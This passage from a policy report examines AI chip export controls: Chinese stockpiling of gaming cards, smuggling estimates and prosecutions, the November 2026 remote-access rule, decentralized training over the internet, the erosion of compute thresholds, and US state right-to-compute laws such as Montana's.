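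- Massive investment: the buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead the US government to respond, and treated it as an upper limit.
- Improved enforcement: the buyers have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of their cards.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds.

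Each card would do much less than a data-centre chip. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035, because data-centre chips are improving more quickly. A stockpile of a million cards would therefore be worth:

- at the 2025 ratio, 1,000,000 ÷ 3 = about 333,000 data-centre GPUs
- at the 2035 ratio, 1,000,000 ÷ 5 = 200,000 of that year's data-centre GPUs

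If each of those 333,000 chips is counted as one H100, together they roughly match one of the biggest AI data centres, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). IAPS expected the stockpile to provide at most a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips China would make for itself. The stockpile would still be enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model on the scale that IAPS expected of GPT-5.

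IAPS thought the choice to stockpile would depend mostly on the alternatives, which have turned out to be good. Smugglers and foreign cloud companies have supplied China with data-centre chips, which are easier to use for large jobs. The American government then allowed sales of the H200. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the January rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. Actual sales have been far smaller. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November.

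Gaming cards have also lost much of their price advantage. A million RTX 5090s would have cost about $2 billion at the launch price but would cost $7 billion now. Known purchases by Chinese institutions are tiny by comparison. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, wanted ten RTX 4090s. But IAPS cited reports that Chinese resellers were hoarding cards, so a stockpile could become attractive again if other sources became unavailable.

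### How many chips smugglers have moved

There is no official count of smuggled chips. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for numbers at a hearing on 3 December 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* discusses the questions that remain unanswered.

CNAS (2025), a think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a plausible range of 1% to 40%.

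Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips. The total came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch warned that the true figure could be higher or lower. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and the total excludes undetected smuggling.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

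*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip-research company SemiAnalysis, gives the largest estimate of the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China: enough to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of this gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country of manufacture, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers. But shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is typical of an AI server and far too high for an ordinary one.

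These estimates use different units. The table converts them to H100s, assuming $40,000 and 1.25 kilowatts per chip.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | Malaysian route, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion gap | 80,000 |
| CNAS | All routes, 2024 | 140,000 chips (median) | 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | Public allegations to the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents | 300,000 |
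| Nanos and colleagues | All routes, up to late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | 1.2 million |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different routes and years. The SemiAnalysis figure relies on private data that outsiders cannot check, so the lower figures are safer to rely on. Even 300,000 H100s is more than IFP estimates China could make in 2026.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, smuggling and rental have nearly doubled China's AI computing power. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI used that estimate in a separate calculation from resellers' trade, so agreement among these three sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

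### Cases, prosecutions and prices

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found on those visits. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. An independent count would be more convincing than Nvidia's assurance, because Nvidia sold the chips.

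In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. In *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, Shilov (2026) questioned whether the listing still made sense. In *Covert Compute*, a C4ADS investigation based on public records, Kondi (2026) identified university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia as other likely routes into China.

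Prosecutors have brought some large smuggling cases. In March 2026 the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. Grunewald calculates that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. Fortune (2026) described a growing list of such cases in May.

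Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald suggest that smuggled chips have reached a leading laboratory, Moonshot AI. According to these filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China that belong to a drone distributor, which acquired them through a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Grunewald observes that in most of these cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. Sellers and officials could have noticed this from the order and the buyer's accounts, without any new hardware. But checking takes staff, and IAPS described the Bureau of Industry and Security as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools. The bureau requested $223 million for 2025, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Bangkok case.

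Black-market prices suggest that the controls still have some effect. In November 2026 Chinese buyers were reportedly paying $1.1 million for Blackwell hardware, double its original price. Chips are getting through, but buyers would not pay double if they were plentiful. At that price, a Chinese company gets half as much hardware for its money as an American company. Smuggled hardware is also likely to come without the manufacturer's support.

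### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could usually rent one legally. A cloud company would install the chip in Malaysia, for example, and the customer would use it over the internet. The chip never entered China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains. Renting was generally legal if neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

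Ownership could be hard to judge. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba, which reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were in China.

The November rule restricts such rentals only when the amount of computing power is "significant". Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to:

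- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 6,704 = about 1,790 RTX 5090s

At the 38% efficiency assumed earlier for large training runs, 758 H100s could do about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Repeating DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run would take them 13 months, so the limit allows moderate projects but makes training a frontier model impractical.

The rule also requires a licence if a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if it was not the original buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider each application on its merits. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

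Some gaps remain. The threshold applies to one data centre, or to several that operate as one, so a customer might avoid it by using unconnected sites that each fall below it. That would work reasonably well for running copies of a finished model, but poorly for training one. The consumer exemption also appears to leave RTX 5080s outside the rule. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

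Enforcement may also suffer from disagreement inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has to enforce the remote access rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule.

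The first effects on trade were large. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

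It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them overseas. The rule may also make smuggling more profitable, because companies that used to rent will now want their own chips.

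### Training over slow links

Rules on clusters and data centres assume that a developer has to put many chips in one place. If thousands of people could train a frontier model together over the internet, governments would have no large building to inspect.

Slow connections are the main technical obstacle. In the simplest method, participants each train a copy of the model and, like groups of chips in a data centre, exchange their proposed changes after every batch. Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits per second. Each change takes 32 bits, has to travel out and back, and the training run has about 235,000 batches:

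- one exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million per second = about 8 days
- the whole run = 235,000 × 8 days = about 5,000 years

A method called DiLoCo, which researchers demonstrated in 2023, lets each participant train alone for up to 500 batches and then send only the total change. The system averages everyone's changes and sends back the result, so the participants start again from the same point. Exchanging data 500 times less often would cut the communication time in Epoch's example to about 10 years. Rounding each number in the changes from 32 bits to 4 would reduce that to about 15 months.

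The copies drift apart while they train separately, so some of the work is wasted. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would together need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Memory also limits home computers, since very few could hold a 671-billion-parameter model, let alone train it. Some projects therefore give each machine only a few layers and pass intermediate results between machines. This becomes more efficient as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data to send but quadruples the arithmetic. The company Pluralis Research has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on volunteers' machines.

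Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because much of the work is writing answers, which machines can do separately. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to write answers. They could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model until the new parameters arrived.

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that the internet could technically support training at frontier scale. The harder problem is gathering enough chips. The largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, training over the internet would catch up around mid-2031.

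Epoch doubted that the growth could last that long, and gave two earlier projects as guides:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. In 100 days that would amount to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

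Bitcoin's owners bought that equipment because it earned them money, and internet training projects would need some similar reward to grow as large.

In March 2026 Covenant AI completed one of the projects on Epoch's list, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch had already reported but far below what the earlier growth rates implied. If those rates had continued through 2026, the largest internet run would now be about 10^25 FLOP and the gap would be about 250-fold.

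A small group of well-equipped participants is a more immediate problem for ownership limits than thousands of gamers. MIRI's draft agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP. The largest cluster it allows without monitoring, 16 H100s, would take about two years to reach that limit. Eight such clusters working together with no loss of efficiency could reach it in under 100 days. Allowing for the losses that Epoch describes, it would take about 12 clusters, costing around $6 million in total. Training over the internet is therefore a poor way to match a frontier laboratory, but it could be practical for breaking a very low limit. Inspectors would have to find the participants through chip sales, network traffic or informants.

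### How thresholds age

A limit on computing power weakens as researchers find better training methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the computation needed falls to about a third of its previous level each year, which is the rate MIRI uses.

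DeepSeek-V4-Pro illustrates the trend. Its main training run used about half as much arithmetic as GPT-4's, yet it is a far better model.

To work out when a fixed limit will permit a model as good as today's best:

years = log(computation used today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Epoch AI's comparison implies that training a frontier model took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2025. With fivefold growth, that would reach about 2.5 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. The table shows how long it would take before a model of that quality could be trained within each limit.

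| Limit | FLOP | Halving every 14 months | Falling to a third each year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order and the California law | 10^26 | 5.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.9 years |
| The November rule's threshold, used for 100 days | 2.5 × 10^24 | 11.6 years | 6.3 years | 4.2 years |
| MIRI's ban | 10^24 | 13.2 years | 7.1 years | 4.7 years |
| MIRI's limit for training without permission | 10^22 | 20.9 years | 11.3 years | 7.5 years |

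An error in today's figure matters less than an error in the rate. If frontier models use twice as much computation as today's figure, the values in the middle column increase by only about eight months.

At the middle rate, about seven years from now an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train a model as good as today's best in a two-year run.

These dates rest on the assumption that methods keep improving at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones. Some improvements may work only at large scale, and small models now improve partly by learning from the answers of larger ones. An agreement that stopped frontier training would end the supply of better answers, so the limits would probably stay effective for longer than the table suggests.

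## The case for open availability: security arguments and right-to-compute laws

Supporters of open availability argue that hardware controls do a lot of harm, much of it to national security. If the harm were small, the controls might be worth having even though they can be evaded and weaken with age. One of the supporters' main arguments concerns only exports, and would hold even if Americans had to register every graphics card they owned.

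### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Most AI programmers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which officially runs only on Nvidia's chips. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has its own platform, so a laboratory that switches has to rewrite and retune a lot of code. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to exploit this by letting Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia's chips. While they stay with CUDA, their spending pays for American research, the tools they publish work best on American hardware, and Washington can still threaten to cut them off. If they cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to get their software working on Huawei's chips.

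Chinese sales figures partly support Huang, who said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The Chinese AI chip designer Cambricon reported first-half 2025 revenue about 44 times as high as a year earlier. Moore Threads, which makes gaming cards as well as AI chips, raised about $1.1 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025. Both companies would have struggled more if Chinese buyers had been free to buy Nvidia's best products.

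But Chinese chip makers are held back more by manufacturing problems than by a lack of customers or money. They cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they print fine circuits with older ones by exposing each wafer several times, which is slow and spoils more chips. They also have trouble making high-bandwidth memory. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

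Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 80% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the plan would provide some 480,000 H100-equivalents. The think tank IFP was less optimistic. Its comparison with the H200 sales that the January rule could permit implies only about 250,000 for the whole country. On that lower estimate, the figures for 2026 are:

- Chinese production: about 250,000 H100-equivalents
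- H200s that the January rule could allow into China: up to 1 million
- H200s that had entered mainland China under the rule by November: about 40,000

If sales reached the limit, stopping them would backfire within the year only if it made Chinese production grow fivefold, which Chinese factories could not achieve. At the actual level of sales, a 16% increase would be enough. The argument for selling is therefore much stronger for small quantities than for large ones, although keeping developers on CUDA also brings less benefit when they can get few chips.

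China's policy is a bigger problem for the dependence argument. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the AI controls, and the fund's third round in 2024 was worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States was selling the less powerful H20 chip to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials reportedly took offence and began discouraging companies from buying the chip. That November they reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects that were less than 30% complete.

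China's government is working hard to avoid dependence, so it probably won't stay dependent just because Nvidia's chips are on sale. It also objects to being cut off, and in November 2026 it threatened countermeasures over the new American limits on exporting and renting out chips (Ferreira, *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, 2026).

China's dependence is also useful to Washington only if Washington can stop the sales later, which requires export controls. The argument therefore supports selling some chips under licence rather than open availability as such. It is most convincing for gaming cards, because students and hobbyists learn CUDA on them and a few cards per buyer add little to what China's laboratories can train.

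### The consumer market and the Air Force's PlayStations

Gamers paid for much of the technology that AI companies now use. In the financial year that ended in January 2016, games brought in 56% of Nvidia's revenue and data centres 7%. By then, Nvidia had included CUDA on its gaming cards for years. Few gamers had any use for it, but researchers did. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, spent five or six days training an image-recognition network called AlexNet on two gaming cards that had cost about $500 each at launch. AlexNet won a major competition by a wide margin, which led many researchers to take up neural networks.

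In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about 9% of its revenue from games and 88% from data centres, so a fall in gaming sales would no longer threaten the development of AI chips. The stronger argument for open availability today is that cheap hardware lets unknown people experiment. When Krizhevsky was building AlexNet, nobody would have given him a place in a national computing programme on the strength of what it later achieved.

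Armed forces have also found unexpected uses for consumer hardware. In 2000, Japan restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 because of its possible military value. In December 2010, the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, unveiled the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer that connected 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles to 168 graphics processors and 84 ordinary servers. It could perform about 500 trillion operations per second, and the Air Force used it to process radar and satellite images and to study pattern recognition.

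Condor cost about $2 million, which the laboratory estimated at 5–10% of the price of a comparable system. The consoles cost roughly $400 each and made up about $700,000 of the total. Sony priced them low because it expected to earn money from games, which the Air Force did not need to buy. Five RTX 5090s now match Condor's peak speed for 32-bit arithmetic.

The Air Force's cluster relied on a PlayStation 3 feature that let owners install the Linux operating system. In April 2010 Sony removed the feature in a software update, citing security. The Air Force could leave its existing consoles as they were, but it could no longer count on replacing broken ones, because new models did not run Linux. A restriction aimed at hackers had unintentionally obstructed a military project.

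Condor is weaker evidence against ownership limits, because a government laboratory that buys 1,760 consoles is easy to identify and could get a permit. An open market also supplies opponents. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold for robots and cameras, inside a Russian attack drone. Cheap hardware helps whichever army adapts it faster, and that army will not always be American or allied.

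### Machines that defenders control

Attackers already run AI on their own machines, and defenders sometimes need to do the same. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to a cloud company. A power station may isolate its control network from the internet. An investigator who discovers new malicious software may not want to share it, or a commercial model may refuse to analyse it. An open-weight model on a local machine can help in all of these cases. It also keeps working when cloud services fail, as Amazon's did in October 2025, disrupting thousands of companies.

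One computer can do a modest but useful amount of work. A 27-billion-parameter model ran at 22 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro, and at that speed a computer left running could write about 1.9 million tokens a day. That is enough to examine a small organisation's suspicious emails and logs, but not the code of an entire operating system.

Yet some of the best public evidence that AI helps defenders comes from models in data centres. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The teams relied mostly on commercial models accessed over the internet. Large agencies can also get private versions. In 2024 Microsoft set up GPT-4 for American intelligence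 agencies on a system cut off from the internet.

The defenders who need consumer hardware are therefore mainly small organisations and independent researchers. MIRI's draft limit would hardly affect them, because it would let each keep 37 RTX 5090s. A rule that made every buyer seek permission would hurt them more, especially if an attack were already under way. Cards that needed regular licence renewals would also hurt them more, because the renewals would be awkward to deliver to an isolated network.

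Freely available computers also help attackers, and a seller cannot tell them apart from legitimate buyers. But a hospital that follows the rules would have fewer ways around a restriction than a criminal who ignores them.

### Who would control the controllers?

The danger of concentrated power is the most serious objection to strict limits. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj discusses this danger while accepting that AI might escape human control. The author reports having played a leading role in advising the US federal government on chip export controls.

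thedavidsj's essay argues that the case for slowing AI down depends on how governments impose the delay, while advocates often present a simple choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay that hardly matters in the long run. Controlling the world's supply of computing power would require severe enforcement, and the resource is extremely valuable, so whoever ran the system would hold great power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society. The danger is greater while many democracies are weakening. The essay suggests the result could be worse than human extinction, because it might include vast suffering with no prospect of escape.

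Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict controls would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 10% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 8%. If only one of these disasters can happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 18%, so the controls are worthwhile. If they raised the chance of tyranny to 15% instead, the total would rise to 25%. Someone who considered tyranny worse than extinction would reject the controls at a smaller increase in the chance of tyranny.

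thedavidsj thinks the added risk of tyranny is probably much larger than the risk the controls would remove, but gives no estimate, and nobody can measure either probability. Commenting on the essay as dsj, its author stressed that the aim was to draw attention to a neglected catastrophe and that the danger from misaligned AI is also real.

Supporters of controls often point to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without becoming dictatorships. thedavidsj considers this a poor comparison. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the mines, enrichment plants and reactors without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so the danger depends on what each user does with them. thedavidsj argues that governments could not control chips as strictly as some propose without intruding on everyone's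 privacy and freedom.

An inspector can measure a sample of uranium and tell whether it is suitable for power stations or weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most power stations use fuel with 3–5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. AI chips have no comparable property, because the same H100 can be used to train a dangerous model and then to forecast the weather.

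In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that the fingerprints came from permitted training runs. thedavidsj spent months looking for a mechanism that would catch only the most dangerous uses and preserve everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

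The comparison with uranium works better for large quantities of chips than for single chips. A hundred thousand data-centre chips connected by fast links have far fewer likely uses and owners than one gaming card. The number of chips in a cluster is a cruder measure than uranium enrichment, but an inspector can check it without reading anyone's files.

Supporters of Plan A reply roughly that way, saying that governments can regulate a few factories and large buyers without watching individuals. This answers the fear of surveillance well, as long as dangerous training still needs large clusters. If better methods make such training possible on small ones, inspectors will have to either give up or search much smaller premises.

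The reply is a weaker answer to the fear of concentrated power. A government that could halt every large data centre could favour its allies and punish its critics without entering a home. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft protect the two governments from each other, but not citizens from their own government. Courts, published decisions, independent inspectors and powers that expire unless legislators renew them would help, but only in countries where such checks still work.

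Open availability would not solve this problem either. Nearly all the computing power relevant to AI is already in large data centres, most of it controlled by a few companies and governments, and a few million gamers with one card each cannot match them. Private machines still matter because they let an opposition party or newspaper run a capable model that no official can monitor or switch off. Limits on large clusters would not prevent this, but requiring a permit for every graphics card could.

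In the essay, thedavidsj accepts some export controls and some rules requiring sellers to know their customers, but argues that stricter controls bring greater drawbacks and risks.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some American states have tried to put the case for open availability into law. Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, signed the first such law in April 2025, according to MLex's *Montana Governor Gianforte signs 'Right to Compute' AI bill* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use computing tools. Under the act, restrictions on owning or using these tools for lawful purposes "must be limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve "a compelling government interest".

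The Act covers any "computational resources", which it defines broadly to include any tool or infrastructure that helps to compute, store or transmit information, in digital, analogue or other form. Hardware, software, algorithms, sensors and networks all count, so the Act covers both an RTX 5090 and a data centre.

The legal test comes from "strict scrutiny", the hardest test that American courts apply to restrictions on constitutional rights. An interest is compelling only if it is "of the highest order" and the government cannot achieve it by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

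- making sure that operators manage the risks of AI systems that control critical infrastructure
- dealing with fraud and deception
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or reducing nuisances, in the common-law sense, from data-centre buildings

A "narrowly tailored" rule does not restrict much more than its purpose requires. If a Montana agency required a permit for every RTX 5090 to prevent cyberattacks, a court would probably strike the rule down. Stopping attacks is probably a compelling interest, but the rule would burden thousands of gamers for every attacker, and the state could punish attacks directly. A rule requiring inspections only of groups of more than 16 H100s would have a better chance, though the state would still need evidence that it was necessary.

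### Gaps in the protection

The Act applies to the state, its counties, cities and towns, and every branch and department of their governments, but not to private companies. A shop in Billings could still require identification to buy a graphics card, as Micro Center does, and Nvidia could still build locks into its products.

In practice, the Act mainly restrains state agencies and local governments. Montana's code places it in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. Its text also applies to the legislature, but an ordinary law cannot stop legislators from passing a different one later. They could exempt a new restriction from the Act or declare that it meets the test. They could also remove the Act's protection from some use of a computer by making that use illegal, since the Act protects only "lawful purposes".

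The central sentence of the Act is also ambiguous. It covers government actions that restrict computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This may mean that every restriction infringes those rights, or that the test applies only after an owner shows an infringement, in which case the Act adds little to the constitution. The New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows that a New Hampshire bill avoided this problem by forbidding restrictions on computing separately from other infringements of owners' rights.

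The view that computing is a form of expression has some support in the courts. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about exporting encryption software that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. However, the court did not rule out all regulation of code, and owning a machine is less like speech than publishing a program is.

### Why the Act cannot stop federal controls

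The US Constitution makes federal law and treaties superior to state law. It also gives Congress power over foreign trade, and Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to control exports. A company in Montana therefore needs the same federal permission to send an RTX 5090 to China as one in Texas. A national chip register, or a treaty with limits like MIRI's, would also override the Act if the federal government adopted it within its constitutional powers. The Montana Legislature acknowledged this by including a clause that the Act does not override federal law.

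Montana has tried to limit federal regulation before. A 2009 state law declared that guns made and kept in Montana were exempt from regulation under Congress's power over trade between states, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that federal law prevailed. A similar exemption for graphics cards would be even harder to defend, because the chips are made in Asia.

A state can refuse to help enforce federal law, though. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not force local police to run background checks on people buying handguns. Congress would face the same obstacle if it wanted local police to check people buying graphics cards. It would have to use federal officers or require shops to do the checks. The Right to Compute Act does not require Montana's officials to refuse such help.

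### The model bill and other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, publishes draft laws for states to copy. Its *Right to Compute Act* closely matches Montana's, but omits Montana's requirement that operators of some AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy. ALEC appears to have adapted its draft from Montana's text, because the draft still lists such policies as a compelling interest and in places refers to "sections 1 through 7", the numbering in Montana's Act, although it has nine sections.

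New Hampshire nearly followed Montana. Its HB 1124 added the state constitution's right to privacy as a further basis for the right to compute. A House committee supported the bill 15–0 and the House passed it on 11 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute*. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, urged senators to pass it too in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026). The Senate instead sent the bill for further study in May, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The House had earlier rejected a constitutional amendment with the same aim. An amendment would have protected the right more strongly, because the legislature could not have repealed it with an ordinary law.

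Ohio's version is clearer about whom it binds. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would stop state agencies and local governments from restricting the lawful use, development or possession of computing resources without a compelling reason. Its definition of a state agency expressly excludes the state legislature. A House committee approved an amended text on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the bill had not passed the House by August, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends on 31 December.

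Other states have made less progress. South Carolina's bill went to a committee in January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* listed no further action by June. A Virginia committee postponed an apparently similar bill in February, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). An Idaho bill failed in committee, as Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported. Of these measures, only Montana's has become law.

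### Home computers or data centres?

Supporters of open availability want governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the tools. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that state laws already prohibit almost every harmful use of AI. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for openness to new technology, fear that officials will one day require a family to get approval to run a powerful home server. They want the burden of justification to fall on the government rather than the family.

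Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its threshold for training a new model was 10^26 FLOP, far beyond any home computer. Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill targeted only the largest developers, but argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce. The worry is reasonable, since MIRI expects that the limits it proposes may have to fall. But MIRI's proposals depend on national governments and a treaty, which state laws cannot block.

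Critics say the laws are really meant to benefit companies that build data centres. Leslie Zellers is a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, a network that opposes state interference in local decisions. She sees a coordinated effort by special interests to prevent local regulation of AI. The network counted 12 bills in at least nine states over two years that would limit local control of data centres or AI, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block*.

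The laws' supporters provide some of the best evidence for this criticism. Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act* quotes Tanner Avery, whose organisation campaigned for the Act, saying that it would help make Montana "a world-class destination for AI and Data Center investment". The centre also praises the Act for preventing excessive local ordinances. Such ordinances are more likely to affect data centres than home users, because local governments decide where data centres can go but rarely regulate the graphics cards people have at home. In Ohio, the House of Representatives lists the state's Chamber of Commerce among the witnesses in favour, and the only opponent it lists came from an environmental group, the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

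But the Act has so far not protected data centres from local governments in Montana. In July 2026 the commissioners of Missoula County voted unanimously to stop new or expanded data centres for up to a year while staff rewrote the rules. The county cited concerns about noise, heat, air quality, and water and electricity use. All 30 members of the public who spoke supported the pause, according to Fairbanks, in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*.

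A developer might still challenge a pause like Missoula's under the Act. The county could reply that noise and pollution are classic nuisances, which the Act allows it to prevent. It would find it harder to defend a complete ban based on electricity use alone, and a court might ask why limits on noise and water would not be enough.

Other legal obstacles may matter more. Residents of Yellowstone County want to require approval from two-thirds of registered voters for any new data centre, but the county's lawyers doubt that this is constitutional because of a state Supreme Court decision about wind farms (Drew, *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, 2026).

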